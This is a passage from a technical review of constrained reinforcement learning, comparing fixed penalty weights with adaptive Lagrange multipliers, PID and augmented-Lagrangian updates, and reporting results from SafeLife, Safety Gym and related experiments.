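*SURF* (2026) reports a numerical test on a frontier shaped like the quarter circle (cos x, sin x), where a weighted sum of the two quantities is always smallest at an endpoint. Minimising that sum with evenly spaced weights reached only the two endpoints. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the larger of the two weighted quantities instead of their sum, reached 16 different points. The weighted sum misses the middle of the curve because it adds the two quantities, and other ways of combining them into one score do reach it.

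Ramirez and colleagues adapted the example from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Korshunova argues that weighted sums of losses are standard practice even though many of the problems have several objectives and should be treated that way. A designer can't easily check for a dent in the frontier beforehand, because finding the frontier near the limit requires solving the constrained problem.

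Dents in the frontier also occur in topology optimisation, which designs engineering parts by deciding where to put material and where to leave holes. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), holes of a minimum size have to appear or vanish suddenly, so the frontier consists of separate segments. Each segment may have a shape that suits a weighted sum even though the whole frontier does not. Limits generally produced more evenly spaced designs than weights did, but a limit can be impossible to meet.

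### Randomised policies

A reinforcement learning policy can get around dents by choosing at random, which bridges and brackets cannot do. Suppose the robot has three fixed routes. The cautious route has a cost of 10 and a return of 12, the middle route has a cost of 25 and a return of 16, and the direct route has a cost of 40 and a return of 24. If the cost limit is 25 and the policy cannot randomize, the middle route is the best one allowed. No weight selects it, because it beats the cautious route only when w is below 0.27 and the direct route only when w is above 0.53. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes the same point with a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a few options.

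If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the cautious and direct routes, its average cost is 25 and its average return is 18. That beats the middle route and fills the dent in the frontier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that randomising fills such dents in general, given bounded rewards and at least one policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare. The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Averaging two such descriptions always gives the description of another policy, and return and cost average in the same way. Over all randomised policies, varying the penalty weight therefore traces the same frontier as varying the cost limit. This remains nearly true for a neural network that can closely approximate any policy.

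This repairs the frontier, but it does not always give the designer a usable weight. In the example, w = 0.4 gives the cautious route, the direct route and every mixture of them a score of 8. Below 0.4 the direct route scores highest, and above 0.4 the cautious route does, so no weight favours the even mixture that the limit requires. Such ties are normal in small problems. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the frontier lies on the surface of a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, so for any weight the highest score is either at a single corner or tied along an edge or face.

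*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the middle one. It cannot stay in the middle room for two steps in a row. A step in the middle room earns a reward of 1, and a step in an outer room earns a reward equal to that room's weight.

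- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the middle room at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the outer rooms.
- If one weight is above 1 and exceeds the other, the agent stays in that room for good.
- If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same score.

The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability. At the correct weights, this policy ties with every other policy, so those weights don't single it out. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread, because constrained problems often have no deterministic solution, while unconstrained problems always have one.

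Deep reinforcement learning probably has the same difficulty. Policies tend to become less random as training proceeds, so one can infer from the theory that a run near a tie would presumably drift towards one corner or the other. The random seed could determine which corner it reaches.

### Searching for the weight

Where a good weight exists, the usual way to find it is to train, measure the constrained quantity, adjust the weight and train again. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits and may use at most about half of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5 per cent of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3 per cent. They then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale and reached 50.5 per cent after five more runs, with a weight of 0.221. The only drawback was having to train seven times instead of once, because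 training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent at every weight they tried.

In a second test, the classifier responded more sharply to the penalty weight. The data are 400 points in a plane, half of them in class 0, and a straight line can separate the classes. The constraint requires the classifier to assign class 0 an average probability of at least 70 per cent, which it can do only by losing accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100, and none brought the average probability within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it near 50 per cent, with a maximum of 54 at a weight of 1. The next weight, 2.15, raised it to 75 per cent and reduced accuracy to 74 per cent. Larger weights reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent.

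They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. Fifteen of them, ranging from 0.00215 to 100, reached the target with an accuracy of 84 per cent, and nearly all of these ended with a multiplier of 1.83. The five smallest moved the multiplier too slowly to reach the target in time.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a weight between 1 and 2.15 that hits the target, and the final value of 1.83 is the obvious candidate. The experiment therefore shows that the useful range of weights is narrow, not that fixed weights fail on this task. The useful range of step sizes, by comparison, covers more than four orders of magnitude. A poor step size also only slows the search for the right balance, whereas training with a poor weight settles on the wrong balance.

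### Preferences and requirements

Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed weights on grounds of accountability. Anyone can check whether a cost limit is met, and raising the limit from 25 to 33 openly relaxes the requirement. Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.35 has the same effect on the illustrative frontier, but it looks like routine tuning.

They restrict their case to non-negotiable requirements. For a soft preference, or a proxy with no clear threshold, they accept that a penalty may describe the problem better, since a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than anyone intends. Much of the work on general impact measures falls under this exception, because a designer who can name a tolerable number of broken vases may not know what value of relative reachability is tolerable.

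They also grant that a fixed penalty is simple to implement and often an adequate baseline. *TherapyGym* (2026), for example, describes training a therapy chatbot on a score for clinical skill minus a weighted safety penalty, with four candidate weights. Without a penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. A weight of 0.1 kept violations low and preserved the gains in skill, so the developers adopted it. But raising the weight to only 0.2 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training, as did a weight of 1.0.

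Two further objections apply to constrained training, the alternative to a fixed weight. It can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies add settings of their own. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may also violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex and generalises no better. Their point about generalisation is sound, but their point about training difficulty is weaker, because a fixed weight removes the feedback loop between policy and multiplier, which is one source of instability. Computing time is a minor concern, since the multiplier added about 5 per cent to a run in one of their tests and less than 2 per cent in another.

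Their criticism does not apply to penalties on only the excess over the limit. On the illustrative frontier, J − w·max(0, J_C − 25) is highest at J_C = 25 for every weight above 0.4, so a designer can choose a large one. In the cosine example, the penalty w·max(0, sin x − 0.5) likewise puts the minimum at π/6 for every weight above about 1.73.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) develops this idea for episodes that break a limit. In a gridworld test, weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 had almost the same effect as no penalty. But this kind of penalty needs a known limit, and a large weight can still cause early collapse.

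### The SafeLife sweeps

The earliest detailed evidence on fixed weights with a broad impact penalty comes from SafeLife, a set of grid environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, trained agents to create patterns, remove patterns or find an exit. Disturbing the fragile green patterns nearby did not affect the task reward. The penalty was w for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals. A separate measure compared the final board with the board that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

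On boards that were initially static, raising the penalty weight w gradually reduced both side effects and task performance. In pattern removal, raising w from 0 to 2 reduced the share of the task completed from 0.76 to 0.53 and side effects on green patterns from 0.27 to 0.10. Wainwright and Eckersley considered a weight of 1 a good compromise for both pattern creation and removal, although safety was still poor.

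Results were much worse on boards with spawners, cells that keep producing new yellow patterns at random. The table shows pattern removal on these boards.

| Penalty weight | Share of task completed | Side effects on green patterns | Side effects on yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

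Because new yellow cells counted as deviations from the starting state, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners. At w = 0.5, they did much more damage to yellow patterns than agents with no penalty. At w = 1.5, they did almost nothing. In navigation, a weight of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64 to 6.7 per cent, but side effects stayed about the same.

A second sweep accompanied a public benchmark that Wainwright announced in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* (2020). The benchmark score, which Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* defines, is

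75·(reward) + 25·(1 − length/1000) − 200·(side effects),

where reward and side effects are fractions and length is the number of steps. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and side effects of 0.375 cancel a perfect reward.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in the pattern creation task, agents could achieve a fairly high reward or low side effects but not both. Every agent in the sweep had a negative score, which is worse than it would have earned by standing still. This result depends partly on the factor of 200, which is itself a fixed weight that someone chose.

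Pattern removal was easier, and most agents had positive scores. Below a penalty weight of about 0.35, the exact value made little difference to performance or safety. Above it, performance fell abruptly, and side effects dropped to nearly zero soon afterwards as the agents stopped attempting the task. Between those two drops, performance and safety were both poor, so none of the weights tested gave a useful compromise.

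In navigation, the sweep varied the discount factor as well as the penalty weight. Larger weights reduced side effects somewhat, but no weight produced safe behaviour. The agents never reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow patterns and avoid the fragile green ones. The penalty counts changed cells whether or not they recover, so it does little to distinguish the two patterns, and changing its weight was unlikely to teach agents the difference.

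The abrupt change in pattern removal resembles the jump between endpoints in the cosine example, but a dent in the frontier cannot explain all of it. If training always found the best policy for its weight, a larger weight could never lead to a higher penalised cost. To see this, take weights w < v whose best policies have returns J₁ and J₂ and costs C₁ and C₂. Since each policy is the best for its own weight,

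J₁ − w·C₁ ≥ J₂ − w·C₂ and J₂ − v·C₂ ≥ J₁ − v·C₁.

Adding the two lines gives (v − w)·(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ is no larger than C₁. If performance and safety both suffer over a range of weights, then either training failed to find the best policies or the penalty measured something different from the side effects in the score. Both explanations are plausible in SafeLife, and the sweep cannot show which is correct.

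### Weights that do not transfer

In the two SafeLife sweeps, pattern removal collapsed at different weights, even though the task was nominally the same. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) compare environments more cleanly in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained sequence models that adapt to a new task by using the record of earlier episodes as input, without changing the network's parameters. During deployment, the agent multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ·ĉ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost divided by the typical variation of cost in that environment.

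An action whose predicted cost is one unit higher becomes about 2.7 times less likely relative to the alternative with λ = 1, and about ten trillion times less likely with λ = 30. Kwon and colleagues tried fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. For each environment, they set a ceiling at the largest tested weight up to which the final return stayed above 75 per cent of its level without a penalty. Below each ceiling, they chose the weight with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce return. No weight met that standard in CarGoal, so they took the one that came closest. They then compared the chosen weights on new tasks with a multiplier that adapts between episodes.

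| Environment | Ceiling | Chosen fixed weight | Episodes over budget, fixed | Episodes over budget, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid with a hidden goal and obstacles) | 1 | 0.3 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal (navigation with unseen hazards) | 30 | 1 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal (the same with a car) | 10 | 0.3 | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah (running with a hidden speed limit) | 10 | 0.3 | 18.0% | 15.8% |
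| Ant (the same with four legs) | 30 | 10 | 17.4% | 18.4% |

The ceilings vary thirtyfold even though the predictions are already scaled, so different cost units can't explain the spread. An agent tolerates a weight of 30 in Ant, but the same weight in DarkRoom would reduce its return by more than a quarter. The ceilings concern a penalty at deployment, so they don't directly give the weights that would work in training, but they suggest that rescaling costs is not enough to make one weight suitable everywhere.

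Adapting the weight gave a modest advantage. The adaptive multiplier reduced the violation rate in three environments, made no difference in PointGoal and did slightly worse in Ant. In PointGoal and CarGoal, larger fixed weights sometimes led to more violations. The inequality above does not rule this out, because the agent does not retrain for each weight. Raising λ reduces the predicted cost of the next action, but the new action also changes what happens afterwards.

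### Raising the weight gradually

Early collapse is often addressed by starting with a small weight and increasing it during training. In the earlier example, the untrained robot had a return of 1 and a cost of 10, so at w = 0.4 it did better by standing still. Below w = 0.1, moving scores more than standing still, so the robot keeps gathering experience. Once it has learned to reach goals skilfully, moving still scores more when the weight is raised to 0.4.

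*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) applies such a schedule to a simulated two-legged walker on difficult ground. With a constant weight of 1, the penalty for failing dominated early learning. The schedule kept the weight near zero for a warm-up period and brought it close to 1 after a million gradient steps, so the reward for moving forward could shape the walker's behaviour from early on.

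Another option is to relax the limit at first. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a limit of η·d, where η is greater than 1, and lowers it in equal steps to the true limit d. With d = 25, η = 2 and a schedule of 100 epochs, the limit is 50 at the start, 40 at epoch 40 and 25 from epoch 100 onwards. The early limit is loose partly because the network that predicts costs is inaccurate early in training and may penalise harmless behaviour. The designer can set d directly as the amount of cost to allow, but would still have to guess the final weight in a penalty-weight schedule.

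Once a weight schedule has finished, the objective is the same weighted sum as before, so the schedule can change which local optimum the policy reaches but cannot make a policy inside a dent optimal. It can also lead to the wrong optimum. In the cosine example, a weight that starts near zero sends x to π/2, where the slope of sin x is zero, so increasing the weight later does not move it away. In all the 2019 SafeLife runs, Wainwright and Eckersley raised their penalties slowly to the final value, but agents with large final weights still drifted into inaction.

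The robot breaks the most vases while the weight is low, which does real damage if training takes place in the real world. The length of the warm-up and the speed of the increase are also extra settings to tune.

The door example suggests that a schedule would do even less for an influence objective. The best behaviour in that example switches all at once when w passes 1, so gradually increasing the weight would only determine when the agent stops opening doors.

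## Why an adaptive penalty oscillates and how to damp it

A schedule raises the penalty weight at preset times, regardless of what the robot is doing. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight according to the measured cost, so nobody has to guess its final value, but the policy and the multiplier now react to each other's changes. In the late 1980s, Platt and Barr showed in *Constrained Differential Optimization* that this process follows the equation for a mass on a spring. The equation explains why the cost oscillates around its limit and what damps the oscillation.

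### A weight on a spring

Take the problem of minimising f(x) while holding g(x) at zero. For the robot, x stands for the network's parameters, f is the negative of the return, and g is the cost minus its limit, J_C − d. (A limit behaves like an equation for as long as the multiplier stays above zero.) With very small steps, the two updates become continuous motion:

x' = −∇f − λ∇g and λ' = α·g.

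A prime marks a rate of change over training time, and α sets how fast the multiplier moves compared with the policy. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second for λ' gives

x'' + A·x' + α·g·∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy back toward the limit. The middle term is friction, and its strength A is the Lagrangian's curvature, given by the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the policy. The first term is inertia. Plain gradient descent has none, so the inertia must come from the multiplier, which grows over many updates and takes time to shrink again.

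Platt and Barr prove convergence by treating the system as a physical one with energy ½|x'|² + ½α·g², the sum of a motion term and a violation term. This energy changes at the rate −x'ᵀA·x'. If the Lagrangian curves upward in every direction (A is positive definite) and x and λ stay bounded, the energy falls to zero, and the run settles where the constraint holds and the policy has stopped changing. With no curvature the oscillations never shrink, and with downward curvature they can grow.

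Platt and Barr found that strengthening the constraint force alone makes the oscillations faster and convergence slower. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* shows the same effect in hardware, where a measured voltage rang around its target after the constraint forces were increased.

### Why the multiplier lags by a quarter-cycle

The ordinary multiplier update adds up all past violations, which control engineers call integral control. The multiplier λ therefore grows fastest when the cost is furthest above the limit, and it stops growing only when the cost is back at the limit. Because λ is then at its peak, the policy keeps reducing the cost past that point. While the cost is below the limit, λ falls, and it reaches its lowest point just as the cost rises back through the limit.

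The multiplier therefore peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues found this 90-degree shift in DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot has to press buttons, and describe it as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller. A developer who plots both curves can use the shift to tell this oscillation from noise.

### One case from start to finish

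Suppose training minimises (x − 2)²/2 with x at most 1. Without the limit x would rest at 2. With it, the solution is x = 1 and λ = 1. Start at x = 2 and λ = 0, with α = 4. Then x' = 2 − x − λ and λ' = 4(x − 1), which combine into

x'' + x' + 4(x − 1) = 0.

At first x does not move, because the penalty is still zero. As λ grows, x starts to fall, and it reaches the limit at time 0.94. By then λ has risen to about 2.25, more than twice its final value, so x keeps falling to about 0.56. Then λ drops to about 0.45, and x rises back through the limit to about 1.20. Each swing is 44 per cent as large as the one before.

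A slower multiplier would avoid the swings. At α = 1/4, x approaches the limit without crossing it, but very slowly. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for these methods rely on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy, so training may pass through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

Their alternative is to let the multiplier respond to the trend in the violation as well as its size:

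λ' = α·g + β·g'.

This adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the friction matrix A. The added matrix is positive semidefinite, so it never reduces the friction. In the example, the equation becomes x'' + (1 + β)x' + 4(x − 1) = 0, and β = 3 gives critical damping, the fastest approach to x = 1 without overshoot. The table compares four settings from the same starting point.

| α | β | Lowest x | Highest λ | Time until x stays within 0.05 of the limit |
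|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.1 |

With β = 10 there is so much friction that x creeps toward the limit, violating it all the way.

### The PID rule

Stooke and colleagues turned this analysis into a training rule. It is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. After each batch of episodes it computes the violation Δ = J_C − d and updates a running sum, I ← max(0, I + Δ). The multiplier is then

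λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)),

where J_C,prev is the previous cost and the three coefficients, or gains, are the designer's to choose. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary multiplier. The derivative term counts only increases in cost, so it resists a rise without slowing a fall.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot's cost has dropped from 60 to 30. With K_I = 0.01, the ordinary rule still raises λ by 0.05, because 30 is above the limit. A proportional term with a gain of 0.01 adds 0.35 to λ before the drop but only 0.05 after it, a decrease of 0.30, so λ falls by 0.25 overall. The penalty therefore eases while the cost is still too high but falling quickly, which prevents the overshoot.

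The integral term is still necessary. In the worked example, a proportional gain of 3 with no integral term would leave x permanently at 1.25, because the penalty would shrink along with the violation that produces it.

The proportional term also acts from the first update. In the table above, λ started at zero, but the PID rule computes λ from the current violation, so it would start at 3. With that starting value, x dips below the limit only once, by 0.025. The total violation (the area between the curve and the limit while x is above it) is about 0.28, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary multiplier.

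A large multiplier causes a second problem, because it makes the policy's steps very large. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole policy gradient by 1 + λ:

(∇J − λ∇J_C) / (1 + λ).

At λ = 9, the return has a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9, so their ratio is still 1 to 9 but the step stays a normal size. The method also predicts future reward and future cost separately, because a single prediction of the combined score would be out of date whenever λ changed quickly.

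### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues added the rule to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. With the ordinary multiplier, the cost in most Safety Gym environments either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. In DoggoButton1, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they plotted, from 50 to 200.

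Their main experiment varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude in DoggoGoal2, where a four-legged robot has to reach goals within a cost limit of 50. With the integral term alone, a larger K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillations shrank to the noise level for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1.

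To weigh safety against performance, they compared total violations over training with final return, averaging four runs per setting. Adding proportional control achieved combinations of high return and low total violation that no value of K_I achieved alone. In three further environments, with a simple point robot, a car and the four-legged robot, it reduced total violations when K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the fast integral term dominated.

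A larger K_I reduced the swings, even though a larger α in the spring equation leaves the friction unchanged. The starting point probably explains part of this. If x starts at the limit with λ at zero, the objective pushes x past the limit before the spring stops it. The first overshoot is then 0.36 at α = 4 and 0.09 at α = 100. A robot that starts out harmless and does more harm as it learns is closer to this case than to one where x starts far above the limit.

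High K_I lowers return for a different reason. In DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues recorded the share of the gradient devoted to cost, λ/(1 + λ), over the first 500 updates. At K_I = 0.1 it jumped between its extremes, so training alternated between almost ignoring the reward and almost ignoring the cost. At K_I = 0.001 with proportional control it was fairly steady, and the robot could learn from the reward at every update. Both settings kept the cost well under control, so the difference would not have been visible from the cost curve alone.

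Derivative control removed the overshoot that remained in DoggoButton1. It also made the cost rise more gradually when the experimenters relaxed the limit partway through a run, for instance from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1. The slower rise gives a person monitoring the system more time to intervene.

### Making the gains independent of reward units

Because the multiplier depends on the units of reward, a designer who rescales the reward must also rescale the controller's gains. The balance between reward and cost can also change during a single run. Stooke and colleagues address this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, |∇J| / |∇J_C|. A multiplier of 1 then gives reward and cost equal influence on the update.

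In PointGoal1, runs with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 behaved very differently without the correction, but had nearly identical cost, return and multiplier curves with it. Measuring how far each objective alone would move the policy's behaviour also worked, but gave less uniform results.

With the correction, the multiplier alone no longer gives the slope of the trade-off frontier. At the constrained solution the two gradients point the same way, so they balance at λ = 1 whatever the limit. The slope is the multiplier times the scaling ratio, so a developer who wants to know how much the limit reduces return has to record both.

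### Why momentum makes it worse

Momentum is a standard way to speed up gradient methods. Each step includes a fraction of the previous one, so repeated steps in the same direction build up speed. Applying it to the multiplier seems natural, but Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, prove that it is equivalent to a negative proportional gain. With step size η and momentum coefficient m, the equivalent gains are

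κ_i = η/(1 − m) and κ_p = −η·m/(1 − m)².

For η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, a common choice, κ_i is 0.1 and κ_p is −0.9. The Nesterov variant gives a κ_p of −0.81. A negative proportional gain reduces damping because momentum keeps raising the multiplier in response to old violations after the cost has begun to improve. In the worked example, a proportional gain below −1 would make the swings grow.

The algorithm proposed by Sohrabi and colleagues, νPI, keeps the proportional and integral terms but applies the proportional gain to a moving average of the violation:

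ξ_t = ν·ξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)·e_t and λ_{t+1} = λ_0 + κ_p·ξ_t + κ_i·Σe,

where e_t is the current violation and ν, between 0 and 1, controls how long the average remembers. For one variable and one constraint, they show that critical damping needs

κ_p = (2|a|√κ_i − h)/a²,

where h is the curvature of the Lagrangian and a is the slope of the constraint. With h = 1, a = 1 and κ_i = 4 this gives the 3 used above. Nobody knows h or a for a neural network, so in practice they suggest choosing a large κ_p first and then searching for κ_i near a step size that suits the ordinary update.

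They first tested νPI on a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between two groups of points. They used data on 100 iris flowers, 70 of them for training, with one multiplier per training flower. They compared νPI with the ordinary update, positive and negative momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that adapts its own step sizes. Every method that did not diverge classified the flowers perfectly, but only νPI found the correct multipliers, and only with κ_p of at least 1. Larger values of κ_p widened the range of κ_i that worked.

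The second test shows the downside of overshoot. An image classifier had to keep at most 30 per cent of the connections in each layer active. Using fewer satisfies the limit but wastes capacity, much as a robot gives up return by avoiding contacts that its limit allows. The table gives each layer's result in percentage points relative to the limit, averaged over five seeds.

| Multiplier update | Test accuracy | Sparsest layer | Densest layer |
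|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 27.8 below | 5.2 below |
| Momentum of 0.3 | 82.5% | 26.3 below | 2.3 below |
| Momentum of −0.5 | 83.6% | 26.5 below | 7.9 below |
| Ordinary, reset to zero once the limit holds | 85.3% | at the limit | 1.2 above |
| νPI with κ_p = 8 | 86.2% | 1.7 below | 0.1 above |

Negative momentum, which corresponds to a positive proportional gain, did not solve the problem at the values tested. Resetting the multiplier nearly solved it, but this method depends on knowing exactly when the constraint holds. A noisy cost estimate could trigger a reset by mistake, and in the iris test resets disrupted training because the constraints for the flowers nearest the dividing line hold exactly at their limits. Sohrabi and colleagues found that raising κ_p steadily reduced overshoot in the image classifier, until the network no longer reached the limit and ended up violating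 the constraint.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Platt and Barr used an older way to damp the oscillations, which was to combine the multiplier with a quadratic penalty, (c/2)·g². The penalty is zero when the constraint holds, so it doesn't move the solution. They used this method to recover a grid of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The multiplier alone oscillated without damping, partly because the objective was linear and so had no curvature. Any c from 0.02 to 2.0 damped the oscillations, and the choice of c depended little on the size of the grid.

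Optimisation theorists call the combined function the augmented Lagrangian. For a limit g ≤ 0 it is

f + (1/2c)·(max(0, λ + c·g)² − λ²).

The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is ∇f + max(0, λ + c·g)·∇g. This is the ordinary policy update with a proportional term, c·g, added to λ. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that proportional-integral control and gradient descent-ascent on the augmented Lagrangian produce exactly the same sequence of policies for equality constraints, and can converge to the same points for inequality constraints.

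The equations show that the PI rule and the quadratic penalty both have the term c·g·∇²g, which might reduce the friction. In the PI rule, this term is inside λ, because λ includes the proportional part. Stooke and colleagues had presented their rule as simpler than the quadratic penalty on the grounds that the penalty adds this term.

The equivalence gives PI control the convergence guarantees of the older method. The plain Lagrangian may curve downward at a constrained solution, in which case descent-ascent can't settle there. According to Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, the augmented Lagrangian curves upward at any well-behaved local solution once c is large enough for that solution, so training that starts close enough converges to it. A larger c also reduces oscillation, but it makes the function much steeper across the limit than along it, so the policy needs smaller steps.

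Their proof assumes one gradient step on the policy for each multiplier update. With several steps, a PI rule holds the proportional term fixed while the policy moves, whereas the augmented Lagrangian recalculates it at each step. In the Safety Gym experiments, Stooke and colleagues updated the multiplier once per batch and took several policy steps in between, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the best-known application of PID control to safe reinforcement learning. For such cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself.

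### When the Lagrangian has no upward curvature

The example of minimising cos x with sin x at most 0.5 shows why the threshold matters. The solution is x = π/6 with a multiplier of about 0.58, and no fixed weight leads to it. The curvature of the Lagrangian there is −cos x − λ·sin x, or about −1.15. This makes the friction negative, which pushes x away from the solution.

A proportional gain κ_p adds κ_p·cos²x to the friction, which is 0.75·κ_p at the solution. In continuous time, the total friction becomes positive once κ_p exceeds about 1.54. For a general limit ε, the threshold is (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), which rises from about 1.02 at ε = 0.1 to 4.6 at ε = 0.8.

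Ramirez and colleagues ran this example with κ_p = 12. At every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8, x and the multiplier reached their correct values within 1,000 steps. With no proportional gain, x oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end of its range, depending on the limit. A gain of 12 would be too small at a limit of 0.9, where the formula gives about 12.1, so even in one dimension a gain that works for some limits can fail for others.

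The intermediate case is a Lagrangian with no curvature. An example is the robot that tosses a coin between a cautious and a direct route, since its return and cost both rise linearly with the probability of taking the direct route. Under an ordinary multiplier, that probability would oscillate around the right value indefinitely, so all the damping would have to come from the proportional term.

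The same should be true of the agent whose influence counts in full as impact. If training maximises influence E and also limits E, the Lagrangian's curvature is (λ − 1)·∇²E, which is zero at the saddle point, where λ = 1. An ordinary multiplier would then have no natural damping where the run needs to settle. This conclusion is inferred from the equations rather than measured. An impact measure that differs from the influence objective would leave some curvature, but its sign would depend on the task.

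### A moving target instead of a fixed limit

PID control still reacts to a violation that may be very large at the start of training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which makes two changes. The first is a target that starts with the same value and slope as the robot's current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. With a steady starting cost of 60, a limit of 25 and a speed setting of 0.1, the target falls to about 51 after ten updates and 26 after fifty.

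The second change adds an observer, which keeps a running estimate of everything besides the multiplier that is changing the cost, including the robot's learning. The rule adjusts λ to cancel this estimated disturbance. The full rule is a PID rule applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target, with a small correction for the target's acceleration. All three gains depend on the observer's speed, ω, which the algorithm sets during training from the cost's recent behaviour.

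Zhang and colleagues compared the three kinds of multiplier in two robot tasks, pushing an object with a car (CarPush) and driving a race car to goals (RacecarGoal). PPO and TRPO learn only from fresh experience, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse old experience. The table gives the percentage of training spent violating the constraint.

| Algorithm | CarPush: ordinary | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: ordinary | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
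|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC violated the limit least often in every row of the table. With PPO in RacecarGoal, it reduced average cost to 30, compared with 54 for the ordinary multiplier and 49 for PID. But violation rates for PPO in that task varied between runs by more than 20 percentage points either way, and the algorithms that reuse old experience gained almost nothing there. Even the lowest violation rate in the table was 29 per cent.

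In RacecarGoal, the PPO version of the full method violated the limit 33 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for PID. Removing only the gradually tightening target raised the rate to 65 per cent, and removing only the observer's adjustable gain raised it to 54 per cent. Both parts helped reduce violations, and the tightening target mattered at least as much as the estimate of disturbances.

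In a separate test of trained policies on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, ADRC cut PPO's violation rate from 28 to 14 per cent at almost the same reward. With TRPO, the violation rate fell from 38 to 12 per cent and the reward rose.

### Damping a policy that generates actions from noise

Most policies in these experiments sample an action from a single bell curve. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, so it can represent several different good actions at once. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) steer each refinement step by the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the action in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* Irregularities in the predicted reward and cost, and swings in the multiplier, then affect the action directly.

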